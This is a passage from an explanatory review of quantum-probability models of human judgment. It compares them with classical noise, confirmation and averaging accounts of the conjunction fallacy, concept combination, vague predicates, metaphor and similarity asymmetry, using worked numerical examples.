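Quantum modellers also use interference to explain mistakes people make when estimating probabilities. The best-known mistake concerns Linda, a fictional woman in an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Costello, Watts and Fisher report in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* that more than 85% of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

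Many other stories produce the conjunction fallacy. *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors* (Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues, 2011) mentions a Scandinavian version, in which people rate a Norwegian student as more likely to have both blond hair and blue eyes than to have one of the two. People also make the error when betting, so misunderstanding the word "probability" cannot fully explain it. In one experiment, people preferred betting that cigarette tax would rise and teenage smoking would fall to betting only that teenage smoking would fall.

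A matching error, the disjunction fallacy, occurs with "or". In 1984 Morier and Borgida found that people on average put the probability that Linda was a feminist at 0.83, but the probability that she was a feminist or a bank teller at only 0.60.

### Thinking of the likelier property first

Busemeyer and colleagues treat "feminist" and "bank teller" as incompatible, because few people have thought about the two together. People therefore have to consider them one at a time, and the model assumes that they start with the more likely one. The description makes it hard to picture Linda as a bank teller. But once people think of her as a feminist, some details of the description fade, and they can imagine feminists in all sorts of jobs, including banking.

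A two-dimensional model shows how this works. The "feminist" line is at 0 degrees and the "not feminist" line is at 90. After reading the description, a person's state has coordinates of about 0.987 on "feminist" and −0.1564 on "not feminist", so it lies 9 degrees to one side of the "feminist" line. The "bank teller" line lies 72 degrees to the other side.

The state is therefore 81 degrees from "bank teller", and the probability of "bank teller" alone is cos² 81° = 0.024. The probability of "feminist" is cos² 9° = 0.976. Once the state has moved to "feminist", the probability of "bank teller" is cos² 72° = 0.095, so the probability of "feminist, then bank teller" is 0.976 × 0.095 = 0.093. This is almost four times the probability of "bank teller" alone.

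As before, the difference comes from two routes that partly cancel. The route through "feminist" contributes a length of 0.305, and the route through "not feminist" contributes −0.149. Judging "bank teller" directly combines them into 0.156, which gives a probability of 0.156², or 0.024. Judging the conjunction uses only the first route, which gives a probability of 0.305², or 0.093.

For "feminist or bank teller", Busemeyer and colleagues assume that people work out the chance that Linda is neither, again starting with the likelier part, "not a bank teller". That chance is 0.976 × 0.095 = 0.093, which leaves 0.907 for "feminist or bank teller". This is less than the 0.976 for "feminist", so the same angles produce both fallacies:

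| Judgment about Linda | Two-dimensional model | Average in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.976 | 0.83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.907 | 0.60 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.093 | 0.36 |
| Bank teller | 0.024 | 0.26 |

The model gets the order right, although nobody chose its angles to fit these averages.

In these models, the squared length is the number one person reports as the probability, whereas in the survey models it was the share of people who would say yes.

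### What the model leaves free

The modeller chooses both angles, and whether the model produces the fallacy depends on that choice. If "bank teller" were 72 degrees from "feminist" on the same side as the state, its probability would be cos² 63° = 0.206. The conjunction would still have a probability of 0.093, which is lower, so there would be no fallacy. Busemeyer and colleagues argue that interference should be negative for Linda because she seems so unlikely to be a bank teller, but they do not derive the sign from anything measured separately.

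The modeller also decides which properties are incompatible and which one people consider first. The rule that people start with the likelier property is an addition to quantum theory, and Busemeyer and colleagues replace it with causal order when one event causes the other. As with survey questions, a familiar pair of properties can become compatible. This is a problem for the model in the Scandinavian version, because anyone who has met many Scandinavians has seen blond hair and blue eyes together and so, according to the model, should not make the error.

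Boyer-Kassem and colleagues object that the simplest quantum models cannot explain the fallacy. Their Grand Reciprocity equations, which most of the surveys violated, also apply to the two-dimensional Linda model. If "bank teller" has a probability of 0.095 once a person accepts "feminist", then "feminist" must have the same probability once they accept "bank teller". Someone who learned that Linda was a bank teller would have to conclude that she was probably not a feminist, despite the description. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues also tested such models by asking people the two questions in sequence, and reported that the answers contradicted the predictions.

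The main reply, as with the surveys, is that the equations do not apply to the full model because it is larger. In the 2011 version, "feminist" covers many combinations of features, such as age and sexual orientation. Busemeyer and colleagues also suggest that people may think back to the description before each new judgment, which would reset the state. That could explain why an order effect is absent, but it also makes the model harder to test.

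### Predictions that hold for any angles

Even the larger model rules out some results. It predicts that a conjunction never seems more likely than the property people consider first, and that an event combined with its opposite has a probability of zero. Evidence on the second prediction counts against a popular rival theory, which holds that people average the probabilities of the two parts. Averaging would place "A and not A" between the probabilities of "A" and "not A", which would be a conjunction error, but people make far fewer of these errors with mutually exclusive events.

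The quantum model also predicts that the error will disappear if people judge the unlikely event first and then use that estimate to judge the conjunction. In a 2003 study by Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, 105 people who judged the unlikely event first gave it an average probability of 0.14 and the conjunction 0.17, which was not a significant difference. Another 102 people, who judged the conjunction first, gave it an average of 0.26 and the unlikely event 0.18, a significant difference. This supports the prediction, although people who have just written down a low number may also keep the next one low to be consistent.

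One result contradicts both classical and quantum probability. In either theory, "A and B" cannot be more probable than "B, given A". But in a 1988 study by Miyamoto and colleagues, 150 people judged the probabilities of events involving rain and temperature in Seattle, and their average estimate was 0.61 for one conjunction and 0.47 for the matching conditional probability. Their average estimate for B on its own was 0.49, close to the conditional estimate, so Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored the condition. Other scenarios in the study gave different results.

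The model is less restrictive about "unpacking", or describing an event by listing its parts. People think death by murder is more likely when the question mentions murder by a stranger or by an acquaintance, but they think death from disease is less likely when the question mentions pneumonia or other diseases. To fit these results, the model needs negative interference for murder and positive interference for disease, and it allows both.

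### Order effects and conjunction errors in the same people

If incompatibility causes both order effects and conjunction errors, the two should occur together. *A quantum theory account of order effects and conjunction fallacies* (Yearsley and Trueblood, 2017) tested this with judgments about the 2016 US presidential primaries. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes the experiment, which had 1,200 online participants.

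Some questions were about a single event, such as Ted Cruz winning the Texas primary. Others were about a conjunction, such as Bernie Sanders losing both the Massachusetts primary and the Democratic nomination. For a third kind, participants supposed that a candidate had won or lost one primary and estimated his chance of winning the nomination, then estimated it again after hearing a second result. Both primaries took place on the same day, so neither result could cause the other.

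In every case, participants gave a candidate a better chance of the nomination if they heard about a loss and then a win than if they heard about the win first. Nearly all the comparisons also showed a conjunction fallacy. Most participants showed both effects, for Democrats and Republicans alike. Costello and Watts note in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* that the two effects correlate reliably across individuals.

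The quantum model predicts the correlation, but a shared cause other than incompatibility could also produce it. Yearsley and Trueblood found that political ideology and thinking style influenced the effects. They measured thinking style with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who answer quickly and intuitively might be more prone to both errors for reasons unrelated to incompatibility. Almost all the participants' results also fell within the range that the quantum model could produce, but this is a weak test because the range came from trying every possible parameter value.

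The estimates also obeyed two constraints that have no adjustable parameters. One, a version of the QQ equality, requires the estimated chance of the nomination after two wins plus the chance after two losses to be the same whichever state's result comes first. A simple rule that gives more weight to recent news can also satisfy this. Suppose that a win in state A raises the estimate by 10 points and a win in state B by 4, that losses lower it by the same amounts, and that the earlier result counts for half. Two wins then add 9 points if B comes last and 12 if A does, and two losses subtract the same amounts. The changes cancel in each order, so the total is the same.

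### Classical probability with noisy recall

Costello and Watts explain the errors without quantum probability. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by recalling or imagining a sample of cases and counting how many fit. The counting is correct in principle, but each case has a small chance d of going into the wrong pile. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

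(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

Noise pulls probability estimates towards one half, raising low ones and lowering high ones. The model assumes slightly more noise for conjunctions, because they have more parts that can be misread.

Suppose accurate counting would give "bank teller" a probability of 0.05 and "feminist bank teller" 0.04. If the chance of error is 10% for the first and 15% for the second, the average estimates are 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.14 and 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.178. The conjunction seems more likely, even though the underlying probabilities obey the classical rules.

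Individual estimates also scatter around their averages, so some people will make the error even when the average person does not. This happens most often when the conjunction is nearly as probable as one of its parts, as with blond hair and blue eyes in Scandinavia. The noise model therefore explains this version more easily than the quantum model does.

In the noise model, noise pulls estimates towards 0.5, so it can make the average estimate for a conjunction too high only when that estimate is below 0.5. Yearsley and Trueblood found conjunction fallacies where this estimate was above 0.5, which is a problem for the model. Costello and Watts reply that order effects may have lowered the estimates for the single events, but say this explanation needs further work.

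### Three identities

The noise model's best evidence comes from combinations of estimates in which the errors should cancel. Under the addition law, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). Noise adds d to each of the four estimates, so it cancels, apart from a small effect of the extra noise in conjunctions and disjunctions. It doesn't fully cancel when A is split into two parts, because P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) has two added terms and one subtracted, which leaves d. The noise cancels again in the Bayes rule identity, which compares two ways of calculating the same conjunction.

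Costello and Watts report averages from three groups of their own, two judging weather and one judging future events such as Greece leaving the European Union. A fourth set, from Fisher and Wolfe, covers 34 personality descriptions but only two of the identities:

| Expression | Noise model | Weather, first group | Weather, second group | Future events | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
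| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | d | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | Not measured |
| P(A and B) + P(not A and B) − P(B) | d | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.43 | Not measured |
| P(B given A) × P(A) − P(A given B) × P(B) | 0 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

Costello and Watts argue that no quantum model produces this pattern. If A and B are compatible, all four expressions should be zero. If they are incompatible and people consider A first, the second expression should still be zero, but it was clearly positive.

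Their argument about the addition law is weaker. They assume that people consider A and B in the same order for "and" as for "or", which would make the first expression −0.091 in the Linda example. But Busemeyer and colleagues calculate "or" by subtracting the probability of neither from 1, and they take the more likely denial first. With that rule, the Linda model obeys the addition law exactly, since 0.976 + 0.024 = 0.093 + 0.907. This result depends on the probabilities of "feminist" and "bank teller" adding up to 1, and with other angles the law usually fails.

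The Bayes rule identity is harder for the quantum model to satisfy, because it compares "A, then B" with "B, then A", and order matters for incompatible questions. For Linda, the two values are 0.093 and 0.002. The personality descriptions, the closest of the four data sets to the Linda problem, show an average difference of only 0.01, although an average over 34 scenarios could hide differences in opposite directions.

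Quantum modellers could add noise to the numbers that people report. Costello and Watts accept that this might fit the results, but object that the noise would then explain them and the quantum part would be unnecessary. The objection has force for these identities, but less for the order effects, which Costello and Watts's basic model does not produce.

### Priming and the QQ equality

Costello and Watts explain order effects by adding priming, in which cases that a person has just recalled for one question are more likely to come to mind for the next. This assumption lets them derive the QQ equality, which the surveys broadly support.

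Let a and b be the chances of a yes to A and to B when each comes first. Suppose that a yes to either question raises the chance of a yes to the other by k, and that a no raises the chance of a no by the same k. If B comes first, the chance of matching answers is

b(a + k) + (1 − b)(1 − a + k) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + k

Swapping a and b leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the total is the same when A comes first. The size of k depends on how strongly A and B go together, which is the same in both directions.

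Costello and Watts also use k for the change in the overall yes rate, which conflicts with their other use of it. If answering no to B makes answering no to A more likely, the overall yes rate for A changes by k(2b − 1), which is zero when b is one half. So the equality follows from a sensible version of priming, but their prediction about the size of order effects does not follow from that version.

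They tested that prediction on the 72 data sets from 2014. The correlation between order effects and their measure of how strongly the two answers go together was 0.41 overall and 0.71 in the 17 surveys with the largest order effects. But the measure is the part of the order effect that comes from people who said yes to the first question, so some of the correlation follows from how the measure is defined.

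### Four experiments comparing the models

Costello and colleagues tested the noise model against the 2011 quantum model. In the first experiment, 83 students in Dublin estimated the chances of 12 pairs of weather events, such as "cloudy and cold". Familiar weather events should be compatible, so the quantum model predicts few conjunction errors. Between 37% and 66% of students made the error, depending on the pair. The only pair with evidence of incompatibility, sunny and sleety, had the lowest rate.

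The second experiment used 66 students' estimates for nine pairs of weather events. It checked five identities, including both ways of splitting an event into parts. The noise model predicts that all five expressions will be positive. The quantum model predicts that they will be zero or, for some pairs of expressions, have opposite signs. All 45 averages were positive, but they imply a noise rate of about 0.25, which Costello and colleagues consider unreasonably high. They point out that a few large values raise the average, and that the most common value was about 0.1.

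The other two experiments used causes and effects. If people consider the cause first, a quantum model allows them to judge the conjunction more likely than the effect, but not more likely than the cause. In the third experiment, 19 students judged events such as a rise in cigarette tax followed by a fall in smoking. They rated the conjunction above the cause 34% of the time and above the effect 30% of the time.

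In the fourth study, 85 Americans ranked statements about six people by likelihood. They ranked the conjunction of cause and effect above the cause alone in 18% of cases and above the effect alone in 13%. When Costello and colleagues counted only the cases in which a participant saw a strong causal link, both figures were 17%.

These results are strong evidence against the rule that people consider causes first, but weaker evidence against projection itself. One of the six people was Jerry, a 60-year-old electrician who had recently won 10 million dollars in the lottery and would retire within five years. Retirement at that age is much more common than a lottery win. If people start with the likelier event instead of the cause, the quantum model allows "won the lottery and will retire" to seem likelier than "won the lottery", the error 21% of participants made. But choosing between the two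 rules after seeing the results gives the modeller another free choice. The weather results are harder to explain this way, because neither rule produces conjunction errors for compatible events.

### Confirmation instead of probability

Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi propose instead that people respond to how much the evidence supports the added property, rather than how probable that property is. The support can come from the description or from the other half of the conjunction. Linda's history makes it much more likely that she is a feminist, and blond hair makes blue eyes more likely. Linda very probably owns an umbrella, but nothing in the description makes this more likely than it would be for anyone else. Their confirmation account therefore predicts fewer errors for "bank teller and owns an umbrella" than for "bank teller and feminist", even if people think Linda is more likely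 to own an umbrella than to be a feminist.

Costello and colleagues describe 2013 experiments by Tentori, Crupi and Russo that separated the two influences. Added properties with strong support but a smaller advantage in probability produced more errors than properties with weak support and a larger advantage. This result is difficult to explain with averaging, or with any other account in which the error depends mainly on one part being likely and the other unlikely. The quantum model can accommodate it more easily, since it also requires the likelier property to make the other more plausible, and the modeller could treat owning an umbrella as compatible with being a bank teller.

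Quantum modellers, as well as Costello and Watts, have cited experiments that seem to contradict the confirmation account. Costello and Watts have also shown that their noise model can reproduce the 2013 results for some noise rates. Costello and colleagues admit that this result will not be fully convincing until someone gives an independent reason to expect those rates.

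## Combined concepts, vague words and metaphor

People make something like the conjunction fallacy even when nobody asks them about probability. For example, they are more willing to call a cuckoo "a bird and a pet" than "a pet". The Brussels group built many of its quantum models on such judgments. It argues that a combined concept is a superposition of its parts, with a meaning that the parts alone do not determine.

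### Guppies, cuckoos and ashtrays

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that membership of everyday categories comes in degrees, so that some birds are better examples of a bird than others. In 1981 Osherson and Smith pointed out a problem with combining such categories. A guppy is a very typical pet fish but not a very typical pet or a very typical fish. Fuzzy set theory, which gives each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1, usually sets the degree for "A and B" to the smaller of the degrees for A and for B. By that rule, a guppy cannot be a better pet fish than it is a pet.

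The guppy is a problem for the fuzzy rule but not for classical probability. If 100 of 1,000 pets are fish, and 30 of those fish are guppies, then guppies make up 3% of pets but 30% of pet fish. If people judge how typical something is partly by how common it is, a guppy should seem more typical of pet fish than of pets.

James Hampton's experiments from 1988 are harder to explain, because he asked about membership itself. Participants rated each item from −3 to +3, and a positive number meant that the item belonged to the category. The item's membership weight is the number of positive ratings divided by the number of ratings other than zero, so it is roughly the share of people who said yes. These examples come from Aerts (2008), in *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, and, for mint, from Aerts and Sozzo (2015), in *Quantum Structure in Cognition Origins, Developments, Successes and Expectations*:

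| Item | First category | Second category | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo | Bird: 1.00 | Pet: 0.575 | Bird and pet: 0.842 |
| Mint | Food: 0.87 | Plant: 0.81 | Food and plant: 0.90 |
| Ashtray | House furnishings: 0.70 | Furniture: 0.30 | House furnishings or furniture: 0.25 |
| Almond | Fruits: 0.20 | Vegetables: 0.10 | Fruits or vegetables: 0.425 |
| Apple | Fruits: 1.00 | Vegetables: 0.00 | Fruits or vegetables: 1.00 |

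Only the apple's weights follow the rules of sets. Anyone who puts the cuckoo among things that are both birds and pets should also put it among pets, so its weight for the combination should be at most 0.575. Hampton called exceeding this limit overextension. Anyone who counts an ashtray as a house furnishing should also count it as "house furnishings or furniture", so that weight should be at least 0.70. Hampton called falling below this limit underextension. The almond's weights break a different rule. At most 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 of people could count it as a fruit or a vegetable, even if nobody counted it as both, but its weight for the combination is higher.

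Most of the weights are fractions with a denominator of 40 or slightly less, so each probably comes from about 40 people. If so, the difference between mint's 0.87 and 0.90 represents about one person, while the cuckoo's excess represents about ten.

The larger violations rule out any classical model in which a category keeps the same boundary from one question to the next, but they do not rule out classical probability itself, for the reason Dzhafarov and Kon gave about order effects. "Pet" may cover different things in different questions. Someone who has read "pet" may think of dogs and cats, while someone who has read "bird and pet" may think of anything that could live in a cage.

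### Interference between two concepts

The Brussels model represents a concept as a state vector. The vectors for "house furnishings" and "furniture" are at right angles, and the vector for "house furnishings or furniture" points halfway between them. Each item has its own projection, which is applied to a concept's vector, and the squared length of the result is the item's membership weight in that concept.

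Write a and b for an item's weights in the two categories. Projecting the halfway arrow gives

weight in the combination = (a + b)/2 + interference

The size of the interference term cannot exceed the smaller of √(ab) and √((1 − a)(1 − b)). For the ashtray, the average of the two weights is 0.50 and the limit on interference is √(0.70 × 0.30) = 0.458. The model fits the one observed weight, 0.25, by adjusting one free parameter, the interference angle. That requires an interference term of −0.25, so the cosine of the angle is −0.25/0.458 = −0.546, and the angle is about 123 degrees.

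The first version of this model failed when tested on unpublished data. Hampton's paper on "or" listed only the items that departed most from the fuzzy rule, and interference fitted most of them well. Aerts asked Hampton for the unpublished ratings to see whether the model would predict those too (*General Quantum Modeling of Combining Concepts*, 2007). For some items the predictions were badly wrong. An apple has weight 1 as a fruit and 0 as a vegetable. These weights allow no interference, so the model predicted 0.5 for "fruits or vegetables", but Hampton's participants gave it 1. The model failed in the same way for gardening, theatre-going and playing the guitar as "hobbies or games".

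Aerts's solution was to add a second component. In physics, a Fock space can describe a system in a superposition of different numbers of particles. Here it combines two ways of answering. A person may treat "fruits or vegetables" as one new concept, as in the first model, or may decide about fruits and vegetables separately and then apply the logic of "or". If the logical component has weight w, the formulas are

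A or B: w(a + b − ab) + (1 − w)((a + b)/2 + interference)

A and B: w(ab) + (1 − w)((a + b)/2 + interference)

The apple now fits if w is 1. A raisin, which also had weights of 1 and 0, scored only 0.9 as "fruits or vegetables", so w must be 0.8, which gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A coffee table had weight 1 as furniture, 0.15 as a household appliance and 0.385 as both. Interference is again impossible, but a w of 0.448 gives 0.448 × 0.15 + 0.552 × 0.575 = 0.385. *Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018), an overview of the Brussels approach, also notes that the model without a logical component cannot represent every combination.

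### How much the fits can show

For each item, the model takes the two separate weights as inputs and fits one more number, the weight in the combination. It has two free parameters, w and the interference angle, and the modeller can choose new values for every item. The apple and the raisin have the same separate weights for the same pair of categories, but fitting them requires different values of w. No prior measurement determines either value.

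Because two parameters are fitted to one number, many pairs of values usually fit. Mint's 0.90 fits if w is 0 and the angle is about 68 degrees, and equally well if w is 0.3 and the angle is about 24 degrees. Aerts and Sozzo interpret w as the share of logical thought in a judgment, and the rest as the share of "emergent" thought, in which a new concept forms. But any logical share from zero to about a third fits the data for mint.

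These formulas still rule out some results, apparently including Hampton's result for the cuckoo. Because everyone called the cuckoo a bird, the interference term must be zero, so the model's value for "bird and pet" cannot exceed 0.7875, the average of 1 for "bird" and 0.575 for "pet". Hampton's figure was 0.842, but with only about 40 people, the gap could be sampling error.

*Context and Interference Effects in the Combinations of Natural Concepts* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2016) presents a later version of the model that removes this limit. Each item first changes the state of the concepts, and another projection then decides membership. This change gives the model enough freedom to fit the cuckoo ratings exactly. Aerts and colleagues say that their formula has a solution for "any type of effect that can be experimentally detected". They argue that the model is not ad hoc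 because it comes from a general theory of how measurements affect concepts, not from the ratings. That may explain why they chose these equations, but fitting the actual ratings doesn't support a formula that could fit every possible rating.

Aerts and Sozzo, in *Quantum Interference in Cognition*, also model how often people would choose each of 24 foods as a good example of "fruits or vegetables". Each food has its own angle in the model. Mushrooms almost exceeded the model's limit for them, with a share of 0.060 against a maximum of about 0.062. Most of the other foods were well inside their limits.

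The emergent component represents "fruits and vegetables" and "fruits or vegetables" with the same halfway arrow, but the modellers allow a separate angle for each phrase, so ratings of one phrase do not constrain ratings of the other. In a stricter test, they would keep each item's angle and w the same for both phrases, fit the model to ratings of the "or" phrase, and then predict the same people's ratings of the "and" phrase.

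### Prototypes and averaging

Psychologists had a classical explanation before the quantum model. In prototype theories, people judge whether an item belongs to a category by comparing it with a typical member. Hampton proposed that people combine two categories by merging the typical features of both into one composite prototype, then judge how closely the item matches it.

Suppose an item needs a score of at least 5 out of 10 to count as a member of a category. A cuckoo might score 9 as a bird and 4 as a pet, so it counts as a bird but not as a pet. If people average the two scores to judge "bird and pet", the cuckoo gets 6.5 and qualifies. An ashtray might score 6 as a house furnishing and 3 as furniture. Its average is 4.5, so it doesn't qualify as "house furnishings or furniture", even though it counts as a house furnishing. So averaging produces overextension for "and" and underextension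 for "or". Aerts also notes that both errors usually move the weight towards the average. Without interference, his emergent component equals that average.

Averaging can put a combination above both of its parts, as happened with mint, because a membership weight is the share of people who judge an item to be a member. Averaging two separate impressions makes each person's judgment less erratic, so if most people's impressions are just above the threshold, fewer will fall below it by chance. The combined weight can be calculated without free parameters if impressions follow a bell curve and a person's impressions of the two categories are independent. For mint, weights of 0.87 and 0.81 give 0.92 for "food and plant", close to the observed 0.90. For a television, weights of 0.70 as furniture and 0.90 as a household appliance give 0.90, where Hampton found 0.925.

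The calculation doesn't always work. A chisel had weight 0.40 as a weapon, 0.975 as a tool and 0.64 as both, but the calculation gives 0.89 for both, so people seem to count the category that fits badly more heavily. Averaging also cannot explain the almond, whose weight as "fruits or vegetables" was more than twice its weight in either category. Some participants may have been sure that an almond was one or the other without knowing which, or may have taken the phrase as a name for plant foods in general.

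Averaging does better with negated concepts. In a later experiment by the Brussels group, a goldfish had weight 0.93 as a pet, 0.43 as "pets and farmyard animals" and 0.91 as "pets and not farmyard animals". The last two should add up to 0.93, because every pet either is or isn't a farmyard animal, but they add up to 1.34, an excess of 0.41. Many items showed such excesses, and Aerts and Sozzo regard the stable pattern of these excesses as crucial confirmation that thought has a logical and an emergent layer.

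Simple averaging predicts much the same pattern. Averaging "pet" separately with "farmyard animal" and "not farmyard animal" produces an excess equal to half the sum of the two farmyard weights, which for the goldfish is (0.17 + 0.81)/2 = 0.49. The excess should be about one half whenever the weights of a concept and its negation add up to about 1. The quantum fit for the goldfish uses sixteen numbers, not all of them independent, to match only eight ratings.

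Compositional theories of language hold that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. The Brussels group argues that phrases such as "stone lion" and "kitchen island" are a problem for this view, since a stone lion isn't alive and a kitchen island isn't surrounded by water. A compositional theorist can reply that "stone" says what the lion is made of, and that "kitchen island" is a fixed expression people learn as a whole. The guppy isn't a problem either if the meaning of "pet fish" only determines which things are pet fish. Which pet fish seem typical may depend on what people have seen in fish tanks. But Hampton's membership ratings need more explanation, because they concern which things belong to a category.

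### "Tall and not tall"

Vague words lead people to accept apparent contradictions. Alxatib and Pelletier showed participants a man and asked whether various sentences about him were true. Many accepted "tall and not tall", particularly for borderline cases.

Projection in its usual form cannot produce this result, because it gives an event combined with its opposite a probability of zero. Quantum modellers instead use interference to model borderline contradictions. Blutner, Pothos and Bruza proposed such an account in 2013, and the Brussels group applied its Fock-space model to the same cases.

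Aerts and Sozzo fit one man whom 1% of people called tall, 95% called not tall and 15% called tall and not tall. They give the logical component a weight of 0.77 and set the interference angle to zero, which makes interference as large as possible. The result is

0.77 × (0.01 × 0.95) + 0.23 × (0.48 + 0.10) ≈ 0.14

This is close to the observed 0.15, but again two free parameters fit one number. Their values also imply that the man is a borderline case, although almost everyone agreed that he wasn't tall.

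The logical component also handles contradictions oddly, because it multiplies the two weights as if being tall and not being tall were independent. If half the people called a man tall and the other half called him not tall, it would give "tall and not tall" a probability of 0.25, when logically the probability should be 0. Aerts and Sozzo later allowed the two parts to depend on each other, which removes the problem but gives the model more freedom to fit data.

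Fuzzy logic offers a simpler account of real borderline cases. If "he is tall" is half true, then so is "he is not tall", and the usual rule makes "he is tall and not tall" half true. People should therefore accept the combination most often for men of medium height. The rule cannot explain the 15% who accepted it, though, because the combination should be no truer than "he is tall", which only 1% accepted.

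On a pragmatic account, listeners usually assume that a speaker means something sensible, so they may take "tall and not tall" to mean "in between", or "tall by one standard but not by another". This also explains why people accept the sentence most readily for borderline cases. The 15% could then be people who answered carelessly, or who said yes because half of the sentence was true. Researchers could test this account by fixing the standard, for instance by asking whether the man is "taller than the average man and not taller than the average man". If people were only reading "tall" in two ways, few should accept the new sentence. The Fock-space model makes no clear prediction here, because nothing specifies how the new wording would change the interference angle.

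### Literal and figurative readings

A metaphor can have two readings at once. "Bob is a baby" can mean that Bob is an infant or that he is immature, and a reader who understands the second meaning may still picture the first. In *Does the coexistence of literal and figurative meanings in metaphor comprehension yield*, Fuyama (2023) used the QQ equality to test whether the two readings form a superposition.

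About 1,000 Japanese speakers took part online, and Fuyama analysed the answers of 949. Each participant read 21 metaphorical sentences. After each one, they saw a literal and a figurative interpretation in random order, and said whether each matched their own understanding. Fuyama could not analyse five of the sentences statistically because some pairs of answers never occurred. For the other 16, Fuyama looked for an order effect and then tested the equality. Three sentences met the criteria for a superposition: "Augustus is a slave", "Nick fell" and one translated as "Sunny is stepping".

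The criteria are weak. The equality counted as supported whenever the test did not reject it. This happened for 14 of the 16 sentences, but most of those had no clear order effect, and without one the equality holds trivially, as with the opinion polls. With 16 tests, about one order effect should reach the 5% level by chance, and two of the three chosen sentences only just reached it, with p-values of 0.050.

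Only two sentences had order effects that remained significant after a strict correction for 16 tests. "Benny is a ghost" failed the test of the equality (p = 0.034), and "Augustus is a slave" narrowly passed it (p = 0.059). Given the number of tests, neither result is strong evidence against projection, but the clearest order effects in the experiment do not support the equality.

Even if the data clearly satisfied the equality, they would not show that the two readings were in superposition, because the equality holds for any starting state. A reader who had settled entirely on the literal reading could still show an order effect and satisfy the equality. Classical readers who sometimes copy their first answer could do the same. Fuyama recognises that the small order effects limit the result, and suggests adding context that favours one reading or both.

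In *From quantum semantic states to quantum semantic dynamics*, Hwang (2026) proposes a more careful experiment on literary meaning. Readers of *The Old Man and the Sea* would say whether they saw the fish as quarry, as a counterpart to the fisherman Santiago, or as a mirror of his struggle. A pilot study would fix the angles between these questions so that researchers could not adjust them to fit the main results. Some readers would answer the first two questions in one order or the other, and a separate group would answer only the third. The experiment would then compare the quantum model with classical models that include memory and changing states.

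Hwang's design has not been tested yet, and the paper says that passing the QQ test would not rule out classical models. But the proposed model is easy to refute because it has only two dimensions, so it must satisfy the Grand Reciprocity equations, which most of the opinion surveys violated.

### Counting words in texts

Some of the Brussels group's evidence comes from texts instead of experiments. In *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, Aerts, Gabora and colleagues (2011) report that counts from web searches show an effect like the guppy effect. They also report that other web counts violate a Bell inequality, which they take as a sign of entangled concepts. Aerts and Sozzo report that phrases such as "eleven animals" follow Bose–Einstein statistics, the rule physicists use for identical particles such as photons.

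Bose–Einstein statistics changes how possibilities are counted. Suppose two animals are each either a cat or a dog. If the two are independent and both kinds are equally likely, the chances are 1/4 for two cats, 1/4 for two dogs and 1/2 for one of each. Bose–Einstein statistics treats "cat and dog" and "dog and cat" as the same possibility, and gives each of the three outcomes a chance of 1/3.

Ordinary probability can produce the same numbers if the animals are not independent. If the first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the second has a 2/3 chance of being the same kind, then the chance of two cats is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two dogs is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Dependence is a sensible assumption for pets, since someone who has one cat is more likely than average to get another.

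The group has also applied the Bose–Einstein formula to word frequencies. It treats each word as a particle and gives the nth most common word in a text an energy of n. The expected number of occurrences is then

1/(Ce^(n/D) − 1)

where C and D are constants fitted to the text. When C is close to 1 and n is much smaller than D, this is approximately D/n. The second most common word should therefore appear about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. Linguists have long known this pattern as Zipf's law, and it has several explanations that do not involve quantum theory. Even random typing produces something similar. If every key, including the space bar, has a fixed chance of being hit, short "words" appear often and long ones rarely, and the frequencies roughly follow a power law. A good fit to word counts therefore reveals little about how anyone thinks.

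Texts come from human minds, but they also reflect what authors choose to write about, what shops advertise and what websites copy from each other. The word "guppy" may often appear near "pet fish" because shops sell guppies, whether or not readers consider guppies typical pet fish. Word counts would be better evidence about concepts if a model fitted to them could predict the judgments of people who had never seen those texts.

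## Similarity judgments and recognition memory

The Brussels models of combined concepts represent each concept as a single arrow. Other quantum models represent each concept as a subspace, such as a line or a plane. Researchers have used subspaces to explain why a comparison depends on which thing comes first, and why people seem to remember one word as belonging to two places.

### Korea and China

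According to Pothos and Busemeyer, Tversky found in 1977 that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. This is a problem for the standard view that concepts are points in a mental space and that closer points are more similar, because distance is the same in both directions. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Quantum Probability Theory of Similarity Judgments*, add that most participants preferred the statement "Korea is similar to China" to its reverse. That preference could be a habit of language, since people say that a bicycle is near a church but not that the church is near the bicycle, though the ratings are harder to explain this way.

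Tversky's participants knew much more about China than about Korea. In a 2013 model, Pothos, Busemeyer and Trueblood represented this difference by giving China a subspace with more dimensions. To judge how similar Korea is to China, a person thinks of Korea and then of China, so the model projects the state onto Korea's subspace and then onto China's. The similarity is the squared length of the vector that results. The model also assumes a neutral initial state, in which the two countries are equally likely to come to mind first.

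In a small example, China is the floor of a room and Korea is a line rising from it at 30 degrees. The first two coordinates give a position on the floor and the third gives height. The Korea line points along (0.866, 0, 0.5), and the person's state is (0.408, 0.577, 0.707). This state is neutral because its projections onto the floor and the Korea line both have a squared length of 0.5.

- **Korea, then China:** the state moves to the Korea line, which is 30 degrees from the floor. The similarity is 0.5 × cos² 30° = 0.375.
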